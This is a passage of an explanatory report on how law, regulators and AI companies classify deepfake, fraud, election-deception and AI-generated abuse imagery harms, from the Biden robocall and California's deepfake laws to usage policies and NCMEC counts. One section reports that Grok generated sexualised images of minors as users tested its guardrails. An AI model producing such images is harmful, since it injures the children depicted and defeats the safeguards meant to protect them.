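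The evaluation found no evidence for the banks' fear that refunds would make customers careless enough to increase fraud. Only 24% of consumers had heard of the policy, so most could hardly have been relying on it. That could change as the policy becomes better known.

How successful the rule looks depends on which losses are counted. Which? gives a refund rate of 97% for claims that the scheme covers. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) reports the regulator's figure of 88%, or £316 million since the rule began, which excludes payments outside the scheme but counts losses above the cap. The evaluation's 65% also includes scams that the scheme doesn't cover, so it is the best guide to how much of the stolen money victims get back. The rate ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, although some of the variation came from how they kept their records.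 Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that the regulator planned to open a formal consultation in December 2026 because of this inconsistency.

### "Pig butchering" and "romance baiting"

One scam that often falls outside the British rule also has a disputed name. A criminal befriends or courts someone online, gains their trust and persuades them to put money into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. The criminals call this "pig butchering", from a Chinese phrase that likens the victim to a pig fattened for slaughter.

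In December 2024, INTERPOL (2024) asked people to say "romance baiting" instead of "pig butchering". It argued that the old term shames victims and deters them from coming forward, but it cited no study of victims' reporting. In *Words matter*, INTERPOL official Gout (2024) defended the change and objected that the criminals had coined the old term. INTERPOL also changed the wording of an earlier press release.

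For *Words Matter*, Muncaster (2025) interviewed people who disagreed about replacing the term "pig butchering". Elisabeth Carter, a criminologist and forensic linguist, said the term discourages reporting and makes it harder for people to recognize themselves as victims. She is not a neutral judge of the change, since Kingston University notes that she helped INTERPOL develop the new term. Silvija Krupena, who works on financial crime, doubted that the word was keeping victims silent and thought they were too devastated and afraid to come forward. She also pointed out that not all of these scams involve romance, so the new name could mislead somebody whose supposed friend offered only investment tips.

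Good evidence supports part of INTERPOL's argument. *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, a 2026 systematic review, found that fear of judgment commonly keeps victims from telling anyone or seeking help. But people can feel ashamed of losing their savings whatever the police call the crime. The closest experiments, in *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts*, tested how people judge a news report of alleged wrongdoing when it calls somebody a victim. They didn't test whether fraud victims report the crime.

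There is no good evidence yet that the new name increases reporting. Comparing police totals before and after the change wouldn't settle the question, because estimates of how much fraud people report in England and Wales range from 13% to 32%. A better test would be to show visitors to a fraud-reporting website one name or the other at random and count how many complete the form. Whatever the result, INTERPOL can still defend the change as a matter of respect. The police would be wise to keep the old term searchable, like the law firm that still lists "revenge porn" on its website. A victim who paid through a cryptocurrency exchange isn't entitled to a refund under either name.

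### The robocall that imitated President Biden

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a company placed 9,581 automated calls to likely Democratic voters. In the calls, an imitation of President Biden's voice told them to "save your vote for the November election". Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and paid a street magician $150 to make the recording with AI. The calls displayed the phone number of a former state Democratic chair who was running a write-in campaign for Biden, and confused voters started calling that number back.

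Nobody had lost money, so this was not an ordinary financial fraud. Authorities and voters went on to try several other categories.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, an offence known as spoofing. That February, the agency had ruled that cloned voices come under the federal restrictions on artificial-voice calls. But Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) points out that neither Kramer nor the phone company that carried the calls was accused of violating those restrictions.

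Spoofing caller ID is illegal if it is done knowingly and with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. For intent to defraud, the FCC required only the first four elements of fraud, so it didn't have to find a voter who had believed the call and stayed home. It found that Kramer had lied about who was speaking, who was calling, and whether voting in the primary would use up a person's vote for November. It also found that he meant to harm the voters and the former chair. The cloned voice helped prove his intent, but the same recording would not have violated this law if Kramer had displayed his own number.

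The FCC checked 3,000 of the calls and set a penalty of $1,000 for each, which it doubled because Kramer's conduct was so serious. He didn't contest the proposed fine. Lingo Telecom, the phone company, settled for $1 million.

State prosecutors treated the calls as crimes against voters and the election. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) announced charges of felony voter suppression and misdemeanor impersonation of a candidate. Prosecutors had to prove that Kramer knowingly tried to deter people from voting by deceiving them for the felony, and that he falsely represented himself as a candidate for the misdemeanor. Voter suppression carries three and a half to seven years in prison, according to Fortune (2024), which also quoted Kramer denying that he had reduced turnout and noting that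 Biden had won easily.

A jury acquitted Kramer of all charges in June 2025 (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). He had admitted organizing the calls, so the dispute was about whether they met the definitions of the offences. The defense argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national party hadn't sanctioned it. Another difficulty for the impersonation charge was that the recording never gave Biden's name and he wasn't on the ballot. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can say which argument persuaded this one.

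Voters had more success in a civil case. A federal court entered judgment against Kramer on all four claims, according to the League of Women Voters, whose New Hampshire branch was among the plaintiffs. One claim was under the artificial-voice law that the FCC had not used against him, and the others were under the Voting Rights Act and two state laws on political messages. The court awarded damages to three voters and barred Kramer from running similar campaigns.

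The choice of category explains part of the difference in outcomes, because a prosecutor couldn't win by proving that the phone number was false. But the state also had to persuade a jury beyond a reasonable doubt against a full defense, while the FCC decided an uncontested case itself. A jury might have acquitted Kramer of spoofing too.

### Making the forgery a crime

Legislators can also make the fake itself an offence, as Pennsylvania did in 2025, so that prosecutors don't have to fit it into fraud or election law. *Governor Shapiro Signs New Digital Forgery Law*, from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office, explains that prosecutors can charge a third-degree felony when someone uses AI to create a "forged digital likeness" of a person to defraud or injure. One of its examples is a scammer who fakes a grandchild's voice to get money from an older person.

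In that example, the law adds little. Taking more than $2,000 by deception was already a third-degree felony in Pennsylvania, so the thief who fooled Ruth out of $8,000 would have faced a charge of the same grade without the new law. A human mimic could do the same to her without committing the new offence. Prosecutors usually struggle with these cases because the caller is anonymous or abroad, and a new charge doesn't help them find him. A scammer who doesn't expect to be caught also has little reason to care which felony he is committing, although state senator Tracy Pennycuick, who sponsored the law, called it "a powerful deterrent". The law doesn't affect refunds either, because if Ruth sent the money herself, her payment is still authorized.

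The case for a digital forgery law is stronger where fraud law is weak. Older forgery law punishes someone who makes a false check with intent to defraud, even if no one cashes it. A digital forgery law can likewise apply before the victim has paid, or when the amount is too small to make the theft a felony. Because it covers intent to injure as well as to defraud, it may also help the teacher whose cloned voice made him sound racist, and it can recognize the person whose voice was copied as a victim. A separate offence would also let officials count these cases, which can't be identified in the general figures when prosecutors charge them as theft.

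Pennsylvania could have obtained some of these benefits by amending its existing laws, for example by raising the penalty for attempted fraud, which would have covered the human mimic too. But that would not have helped the teacher, and cases like his are the best reason for a separate offense. They are also the cases in which defendants are most likely to raise a free speech defense, because people clone voices for satire as well as for revenge.

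## Speech as a limit on what the state may do

Fraud, harassment and the other harm categories give an injured person legal grounds to act against whoever injured her. Free speech mostly protects the person who made the picture or recording, because it requires the state to justify punishing him. If he wins, he goes free or the court strikes down the whole law, and the person he hurt gets no remedy.

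In the United States, the First Amendment restrains only the government. It binds legislatures, prosecutors and public schools, but not a private school, a social network or an AI company. A ruling that California can't ban a deepfake of a candidate therefore doesn't oblige X to carry it.

### How American courts test a law

When someone challenges a law on free speech grounds, a judge asks roughly these questions:

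1. Does the law depend on what people say? A ban on loudspeakers after midnight applies whatever comes out of them. A ban on fake videos of candidates depends on the topic, so it is "content-based", and courts are much more suspicious of it.
2. Does the law cover only unprotected speech? The list is short. It includes incitement, true threats, defamation, fraud, obscenity, CSAM and speech that is part of committing a crime.
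3. If it goes further, can it survive strict scrutiny? The state has to prove that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive law would serve it. Most laws fail, though Vermont's law on intimate images passed.
4. Is it overbroad, like the cyberbullying law in Marquan M.'s case and the spam law in Jeremy Jaynes's? If so, prosecutors can't use it against anyone.

The Supreme Court has been unwilling to add to the list of unprotected kinds of speech. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a man had been sentenced to more than three years in prison for selling dogfighting videos, under a federal ban on selling depictions of animal cruelty. The government defended the ban by proposing that judges weigh the value of a kind of speech against the harm it does to society. The Court rejected this by eight votes to one, because the list consists of kinds of speech that governments have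 traditionally been free to punish, and judges can't add to it whenever some other kind seems worthless. A legislature therefore can't simply declare deepfakes unprotected, and a law against them has to fit an existing category or pass strict scrutiny.

Falsehood isn't on the list either. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor, which was a crime under federal law. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), six justices voted to strike the law down, though they disagreed about how strict the test should be. The state can punish lies that do some specific harm, as fraud and perjury do, but this law covered idle boasts as well as swindles. In 2013 Congress passed a new version that covers only people who lie about medals to get money or another tangible benefit, which in effect makes the offence a kind of fraud.

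European courts do more of the weighing that the American justices refused to do in *Stevens*. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict expression by law if the restriction serves a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". A woman shown in a fake has a right to respect for her private life, which judges treat as equal in principle to the right to free expression. They consider how much the publication adds to public debate, how it affected her and how severe the penalty is. This gives victims a better chance but leaves speakers less sure of what they may lawfully say. In France, a 2018 law lets a judge act within 48 hours against false claims spread deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means before a national election. The Constitutional Council accepted the law, but only for claims that are plainly false and plainly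 likely to distort the vote.

### Sexual images of children who do not exist

AI can now generate images that look just like CSAM without involving any child. These images are hard to place on the American list of unprotected kinds of speech, because the Supreme Court put CSAM on that list to protect the children in it.

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court allowed states to punish the sale of sexual images of children even if the images weren't obscene. Making them involved abusing a child, circulating them prolonged the harm, and selling them gave people a reason to make more. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this to possession at home. A 1996 federal law banned both altered pictures of identifiable minors and any image that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down the second ban. It reasoned that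 *Ferber* had depended on how the images were made, and that an image made without a child doesn't record a crime or create a victim.

Congress then turned to obscenity law, with a 2003 statute that prohibits obscene depictions of minors in sexually explicit conduct and expressly covers minors who don't exist. Prosecutors must satisfy the usual test for obscenity. An average person applying community standards must find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex. The work must also show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A jury would probably have little trouble finding that a photorealistic picture of child abuse meets this test. But in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that a state can't punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home.

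Steven Anderegg's case depended on that exception. According to prosecutors, he used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that runs on a personal computer, to make hundreds of sexual images of young children, and sent some to a minor on Instagram. Meta reported the account in October 2023. The government charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with transferring them to a minor, and conceded that the pictures showed no actual child. A federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed only the possession charge.

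In August 2026, a unanimous panel of the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin upheld the dismissal in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026). The government argued that such images help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal, feed the market for real CSAM and make real cases harder to prove. Writing for the panel, Lee answered that the Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in 2002, and that a lower court must follow that decision even if it has misgivings.

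| Type of image | Can the state punish distributing it? | Can it punish having it at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Real child | Yes, obscene or not | Yes |
| A real child's face edited into a sexual picture | Usually; the Supreme Court left the question open in 2002 | Usually, on the same basis |
| No real child, obscene | Yes | No, under the *Anderegg* ruling |
| No real child, not obscene | No | No |

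The ruling is narrow. Anderegg still faces the other three charges, including the one about the minor he allegedly contacted. The ruling also doesn't protect a boy who runs a classmate's photograph through a nudify app, because she is a real person.

In a separate opinion, Lee and one colleague nevertheless asked the Supreme Court for guidance. Two commentators at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, agreed. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, thought the reasons behind the 2002 decision at least deserved reconsideration. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, called on the Court to clarify the law. The Court had apparently not taken up the question by early December 2026.

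Newer technology has strengthened the government's argument about proof more than its other arguments. In 2002 the Court could treat perfect fakes as a prediction. Now police may spend time searching for a child who does not exist, and an offender can try to pass off a real photograph as a generated one. Justice Thomas wrote in 2002 that if such claims began to defeat prosecutions, the government might have a compelling reason to ban some lawful images. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if they showed that this has happened. In *Anderegg* they largely repeated their old arguments, and Lee found the research inconclusive on whether such images lead people to abuse children.

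Lee also raised the possibility, which the government had not, that demand for AI-made images might create demand for real ones to train on, since researchers found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset for training image generators. That would supply the harm to real children on which *Ferber* and *Osborne* depended. But if the wrong lies in the abusive training data, every picture from the same model has the same origin, including a picture of a cat. The argument seems better suited to a case against whoever collected the data or trained the model.

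### California's laws on election deepfakes

Christopher Kohls posts political videos under the name "Mr. Reagan". In July 2024 he published a parody campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice ridiculed her candidacy. According to a federal judge's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), California's legislature passed AB 2839 in response to his videos and other deepfakes. The order blocked most of the law within weeks.

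AB 2839 barred people from distributing "materially deceptive" media around an election. The ban covered realistic fakes that showed a candidate doing or saying something he hadn't and were reasonably likely to harm his reputation or his chances, and certain fakes about election officials and voting equipment. Anyone who received one could sue. A companion law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove such posts when users reported them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025).

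Judge John Mendez struck down both AB 2655 and AB 2839 in August 2025, for different reasons. Section 230 immunity protected platforms from AB 2655, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025). That ruling did not decide the free speech question. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez (2025) decided it for AB 2839, applying the tests roughly in order.

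Judge Mendez found AB 2839 content-based because it applied only to certain political subjects. He found that it also discriminated by viewpoint, since it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not ones that flattered the candidate. California compared the law to defamation and fraud, but Mendez thought it went well beyond both. Only the person whose reputation suffers can sue for defamation, whereas AB 2839 let any recipient sue over harm that was only likely. It also did not require reliance or loss, as fraud does.

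Applying strict scrutiny, Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections and cited the Biden robocall as a real danger. The state lost because less restrictive laws were available. It could have targeted lies that actually interfere with voting, or provably false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could also have limited the right to sue to candidates harmed by a fake.

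The law's exception for satire didn't save it, because satirists still had to display a notice that the video was manipulated, in lettering so large that it could fill the screen. Mendez wrote that this "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, partly because California couldn't say whether Kohls's video violated it, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page by HLLI, the legal group that represents Kohls. The EU is more willing to require labels. Its AI Act obliges companies to mark AI-generated output. Masnick thinks this rule will mostly burden people who use the tools properly.

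California appealed in September 2025. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that the platforms asked the Ninth Circuit to keep AB 2655 blocked. The court apparently hadn't ruled by early December 2026.

Other states have mostly lost too. In January 2026 a federal judge struck down Hawaii's ban on deceptive election media because it discriminated by content and speaker, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Montana's law applied to AI fakes in the 60 days before an election. Dan Bartel, a former state senator, had sent mailers showing three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). Political opponents filed complaints. The day before an August court hearing, the state's election regulator conceded that the mailers were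 protected satire, according to HLLI, which represents Bartel. A judge ruled for his side in September, Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

In February 2026, an appeals court refused a state legislator's request for an emergency order against Minnesota's 2023 ban on political deepfakes, mainly because she had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The ban remained in force, but the court left its constitutionality to be decided later. Congress has passed no rules on AI in elections, and Shapanka, in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, saw no consensus among the states. Campaigns had to work with rules written for other problems.

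### Do elections need a rule of their own?

Supporters of a special rule argue first that defamation law is too slow. If a fake appears three days before an election, a candidate can win a defamation suit two years later and still have lost the seat. Defamation law also treats her as the only victim, even though the voters were the ones deceived. Ordinary fraud law usually requires a financial loss, which a deceived voter doesn't suffer. California's expert told the court that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread faster than officials can correct them.

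Some of the law's defenders preferred a different category, impersonation. The Campaign Legal Center's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) describes AB 2839 as a ban on deepfakes "impersonating candidates or election officers". EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) compares it to laws against posing as an official or using someone's likeness without permission. The comparison is clever because a judge can apply those laws without deciding whether a political claim is true. But EPIC conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly", and Mendez used that concession.

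Opponents reply that existing law and public argument are enough. Mendez listed defamation, privacy and copyright claims as alternatives. The Liberty Justice Center's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026) argues that people can answer a fake with more speech, and that the government shouldn't be "the arbiter of truth in political debate". The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Grok and to Community Notes, which X users write to correct each other's posts.

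Defamation is a better remedy against a deepfake of a candidate than its reputation suggests. A public figure normally has to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, which is difficult with a rumor. But someone who makes a deepfake knows that it is fake. The candidate's main problems are that a lawsuit is slow and that the maker is hard to identify. People who repost the video are harder to sue, since many of them believe it.

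None of this helps voters, so the opponents' list of alternatives has a gap. Mendez's suggested rule on false statements about voting would fill the most important part of that gap. It could have covered the claim in the Biden robocall about saving a vote for November. Officials can check such a claim against the election calendar without taking a political side.

That would leave lies about a candidate's character or opinions, where the case for a special rule is weakest because the officials who enforce it have a stake in who wins and opponents can use it to harass each other. In one small example, Bartel's mailers led to complaints, a lawsuit and months of uncertainty before the regulator accepted that they were satire. A rule that works quickly enough to stop a fake before election day will also stop some jokes, and a later apology won't make up for the days the satirist lost.

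### Facebook's category for conduct

Private platforms don't have to pass any of these tests, but they also dislike deciding which political claims are true. In 2018 Nathaniel Gleicher, Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, introduced "coordinated inauthentic behavior", a category that seemed to avoid this problem. According to a talk by Richard Rogers that Bruns (2024) recounts in *Towards a New Typology for ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour’*, the term at first meant groups of pages or people working together to mislead others.

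The category of coordinated inauthentic behavior came out of the Russian campaign around the 2016 US election. In *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*, François and douek trace how public and regulatory pressure over that campaign led platforms to write new policies and report regularly on what they removed. Content was a poor guide to identifying such campaigns because operators reused genuine posts to build an audience, and real people unwittingly shared the operators' memes. Facebook therefore came to require fake accounts in its definition, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*.

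This rule allows 500 volunteers to post the same false slogan under their own names, but prohibits a consultant from posting true statements from 500 invented accounts. Spamhaus's definition of spam also ignores content. Kalenský points out in *What more could we want from social media platforms* that this approach also helped platforms politically, because they could deny being a "Ministry of Truth".

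The law professor evelyn douek doubted that the category avoids judgment. In a 2020 article quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), she argued that coordination and authenticity are "not binary states but matters of degree". Most people who post online are trying to get the algorithm to promote their posts, and campaigns routinely organize their supporters. Someone at the company has to decide how much of this to allow, and all sides will exploit the ambiguity.

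Her criticism applies most strongly to the word "coordinated". Whether an account is fake is more definite, and Facebook can often check it, so requiring a fake account does limit the company's discretion. But it also leaves many deceptive campaigns outside the rule. A politician who lies to millions of followers under his own name, for example, isn't inauthentic in Facebook's sense. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, a review of recent research, summarizes an argument by Hurcombe that Meta's use of the term draws attention away from the platform's design and from hyperpartisan accounts that are genuine.

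### From misinformation to censorship

Platforms judged some content, above all during the pandemic, and called false claims "misinformation". Since 2025 the US government and several companies have increasingly called that work censorship. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking program, and Mark Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Later that month, President Trump signed an order accusing the previous administration of suppressing speech under the guise of fighting misinformation. The National Science Foundation canceled grants for misinformation research that April. In December the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. One was Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which soon afterwards published estimates of how many sexualised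 images Grok had produced.

The new label changes who counts as the victim. Under "misinformation", the victim is the reader who believed a false claim or the person the claim hurt. Under "censorship", the victim is the person whose post the platform removed or marked as false, and the fact-checker becomes the wrongdoer.

Critics of the old category had good reasons, because "misinformation" has no fixed elements and its meaning depended on whoever was applying it. In early 2021 Facebook banned claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made, then dropped the ban a few months later as scientists and officials took the possibility more seriously. Federal officials had also pressed platforms to remove posts about the pandemic. The Supreme Court considered that pressure in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) but dismissed the case because the plaintiffs couldn't show that it had caused the removals they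 challenged.

In constitutional law, censorship requires government action. Officials who threaten a platform until it deletes a post may violate the First Amendment, but a platform that deletes the post on its own initiative does not. The Supreme Court has indicated that such moderation is itself protected expression, as Masnick emphasizes in writing about the dispute over Florida's social media law. A researcher who publishes a report on false claims is also speaking. If the state punishes her for the report, she has a better claim to be a victim of censorship than any users whose posts platforms removed because of her work.

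Meta kept conduct as a harm category after announcing in January 2025 that it would end fact-checking in the United States. In May 2025, it reported that it had removed networks of fake accounts from China, Iran and Romania.

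## How AI companies classify misuse

An AI company writes a usage policy that sets out what people may not do with its models, and it can close the account of anyone who breaks the rules. It doesn't need a statute or a jury to do this, and it can also forbid things that a legislature can't, such as lawful pornography.

The large American developers prohibit most of the misuse described so far, but they classify it under different headings. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, 2026. xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXSI in its policy, last revised that policy in August (SpaceXSI, 2026). Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has not changed since December 2024, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most detailed of the group. Meta has different rules for different products. Its *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* covers an older model that anyone can download,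 while customers who use Meta's newer models through its paid interface must follow another policy, according to a copy of the terms on ConductAtlas. The Meta column below describes only the Llama 3 policy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 3) | SpaceXSI (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCII | "Protect people", beside sexual violence | Cruel or abusive conduct, beside bullying | Dangerous or illegal activities | Not named | Privacy and publicity rights |
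| Harassment | "Protect people" | Cruel or abusive conduct | Sexual, violent, hateful or harmful content | Violating the law or others' rights | Not named, though stalking and doxing are |
| Impersonation | "Empower people", beside fraud; also privacy | Disinformation; deceptive campaigns | Misinformation and misrepresentation | Deception | Privacy and publicity rights |
| Scams | "Empower people" | Fraudulent or predatory practices | Misinformation and misrepresentation | Deception | Harmful or abusive activity, beside hacking |
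| Spam | "Empower people" | Fraudulent or predatory practices | Security, beside phishing and malware | Deception | Harmful or abusive activity, beside hacking |
| Election deception | "Empower people", with a ban on campaigning | A heading of its own | Misinformation and misrepresentation | Not named, though disinformation is | Not named |

### What follows from the heading

The heading a company puts a rule under probably changes little by itself. When Google regrouped its prohibitions, it announced in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it had added no rules and would enforce the old ones as before. X likewise merged its rules on spam, impersonation and scams into one "Authenticity" policy and kept the wording, according to X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report*. Google's own grouping is also inconsistent, since its policy lists non-consensual intimate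 imagery among illegal activities, while its help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, treats it as a privacy violation.

The wording of a rule matters more than its heading. xAI treats a fake nude as a violation of privacy or of the right of publicity, a person's right to control commercial use of her likeness. Its policy forbids users to alter a real person's likeness "to depict them in an intimate or sexual context". This avoids the trouble that American privacy offences have with fakes, because it doesn't depend on any expectation of privacy. It also seems broad enough to cover the bikini pictures that the Take It Down Act leaves out. Even a broad rule has to be enforced, however, and in January 2026 Grok was making sexualised pictures of minors in apparent violation of the policy xAI had then, as Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI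 Guardrails* (2026) reported.

Anthropic's rule on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) also covers threats to share it and tools designed to produce it, so it would apply to someone who used Claude, Anthropic's model, to write the code for a nudify app. The Llama 3 policy doesn't mention NCII, so a reader has to rely on its clauses about sexual violence, harassment and other people's rights. Meta's later rules for developers of apps for its AI glasses, from September 2026, do name NCII, alongside human trafficking and sexual violence (Meta, 2026). The omission from the Llama 3 policy may make little practical difference, because Meta has no account to close when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

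The policies differ most on elections. OpenAI prohibits political campaigning, which its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines as campaign messaging at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A candidate who uses ChatGPT to write 200,000 truthful emails about herself therefore breaks the rules. Anthropic's rules on democratic processes mostly cover deception. One of them, against automated calls to voters that conceal their artificial origin, closely matches the Biden robocall. xAI's policy would classify the same call as deceptive impersonation, which covers the harm to Biden but not to the voters.

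### One video under three policies

A harm category can decide the outcome when it has its own test, as in Meta's rules for Instagram posts. In September 2025, someone posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Two users reported it as pornography, but nobody at Meta reviewed the reports. One of them then appealed to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. The user told the Board that the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend, who hadn't consented and had already closed her account.

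The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026) records how Meta assessed the video under three policies. Meta reviewed it after the Board raised it, and decided to leave it up for adults only.

| Meta policy | Was the woman nude or nearly nude? | Did Meta need a sign that she hadn't consented? | Meta's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity | No | No | Restrict to adults |
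| Bullying and Harassment | No | No | No violation |
| Adult Sexual Exploitation | Yes, because this policy also counts lingerie | Yes | No violation without such a sign |

The policy that covered the picture required a sign of non-consent, and the two policies without that requirement didn't apply. Under Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* policy, the sign must be a vengeful caption or comment, an independent source such as the police or the press, or a report from the person shown. Meta told the Board that it would have removed the video if the woman had reported it herself.

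The Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the video. It reasoned that AI-generated sexual impersonations are non-consensual by default, so identifying a video as one should count as a sign that the person depicted did not consent. It also asked Meta to list such impersonations separately from "harassment" and "nudity" in its reporting forms.

In *Comment on Meta's Oversight Board on Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation*, Skeadas, Amos and colleagues (2026) argued that Meta used the wrong policy because it judged the video solely by its nudity standard. But the Board's record shows that Meta also gave reasons under the other two policies, though it may have worked them out only when the Board asked. A moderator who had applied the right policy on the first day would still have left the video up, because the woman hadn't reported it.

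### What happens after a request

Suppose the boy in the invented example gives his classmate's photograph to a general chatbot instead of a nudify app. The company can respond at several points. The model may refuse because the developer trained it to. A filter, separate software that checks requests and answers for particular categories of harm, may block the picture even if the model doesn't refuse. Staff or software may then warn the boy, limit his use or close his account. For a few categories, the company also reports the incident to an outside authority.

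The harm category affects each step of the response, including whether anyone can get an exemption. Anthropic notes that a blocked request doesn't by itself mean the user broke the rules, and it lets security researchers and life scientists apply for looser filters. Such exemptions make sense when a professional and a criminal may ask the same question. OpenAI also makes case-by-case exceptions, for instance for national security work. Hardly anyone has a professional reason to make a fake nude image of a classmate, so a company can block that request for everyone.

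Penalties also vary. After repeated violations, Google can restrict the user's whole Google account, which for many people includes years of email and photographs. Google and OpenAI both allow appeals.

A ban does little for anybody the user has already hurt. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI described accounts it had closed, some of which belonged to romance scammers and to people posing as law firms and American officials. Several had used ChatGPT alongside other tools, including social media accounts that OpenAI can't close. A victim who sent one of these scammers her savings has to try to recover them through her bank, with the difficulties that Ruth had. Victims of NCII have a little more recourse. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) describes how anyone affected can ask xAI to remove real or synthetic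 images from Grok. xAI published it in May 2026, the month the Take It Down Act's removal duty took effect.

For most kinds of misuse, an American company can choose whether to call the police. The main exception is the duty to report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), whose CyberTipline makes reports available to law enforcement. A large provider that knowingly fails to report such material can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence, but the law doesn't require providers to search for it.

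Company policies go further than this duty. Anthropic promises to report AI-generated CSAM, attempts to help produce or spread it, and situations where a child may be at imminent risk. It counts anyone under 18 as a child whatever the local law, and it forbids sexualizing minors even in fiction. So if the classmate is fifteen, the boy's request could lead to a police investigation, but if she is nineteen, he will probably lose his account at most. Techdirt noted in July 2026 that police had arrested several people for making CSAM with Grok, in some cases after X reported them to NCMEC. xAI has also sued a user over it.

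### What counted as an "AI-related" report in 2025

NCMEC publishes a count of CyberTipline reports with a "nexus" to generative AI. The count was 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 1.5 million in 2025. It is not limited to reports of AI-made abuse images, so the increase of about 22-fold from 2024 to 2025 does not measure growth in those images.

Most of the increase had nothing to do with AI-made images. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* attributes 1.1 million of the reports to Amazon AI Services. Amazon had been scanning data that it collected to train its models, some of it from the public web, by comparing a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each file with those of known abuse images. Its reports therefore concerned existing pictures of real victims, as Stanford's Center for Internet and Society explained after Bloomberg uncovered this in January 2026. A match can be wrong, so not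 every report necessarily involved CSAM. Amazon told Engadget that it knew of no case in which its own models had generated CSAM (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*).

NCMEC said the reports were of little use to the police because they contained no information about an offender or a victim. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called Amazon "an outlier" and said the volume raised many questions about where the data came from. A year earlier, Amazon and its subsidiaries had sent 64,195 reports of every kind, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon argued that scanning training data can't yield the detail that a consumer service can. This is partly fair, since a file copied from the web has no user account attached, but Amazon hasn't disclosed where it got the files.

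The misunderstanding lasted for months. In 2025 the New York Times described the 485,000 reports NCMEC counted in the first half of the year as reports of AI-generated material. A day later it corrected this to include attempts to create such material. Techdirt pointed out that the correction was still wrong about most of the reports, because nearly 80% of them involved no AI-generated CSAM.

Without Amazon, about 400,000 reports remain for 2025, roughly six times the previous year's total. Childlight, a research institute on child safety, apparently uses this lower number. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) gives its figure as "more than 400,000", from the same NCMEC data, and warns that many of the reports don't establish what part AI played. More than 12,000 of the remaining reports were also about material in training data, and others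 concerned chats or files with some connection to AI. The count may also miss some AI-made material, because a company may report a realistic fake without realizing that AI made it.

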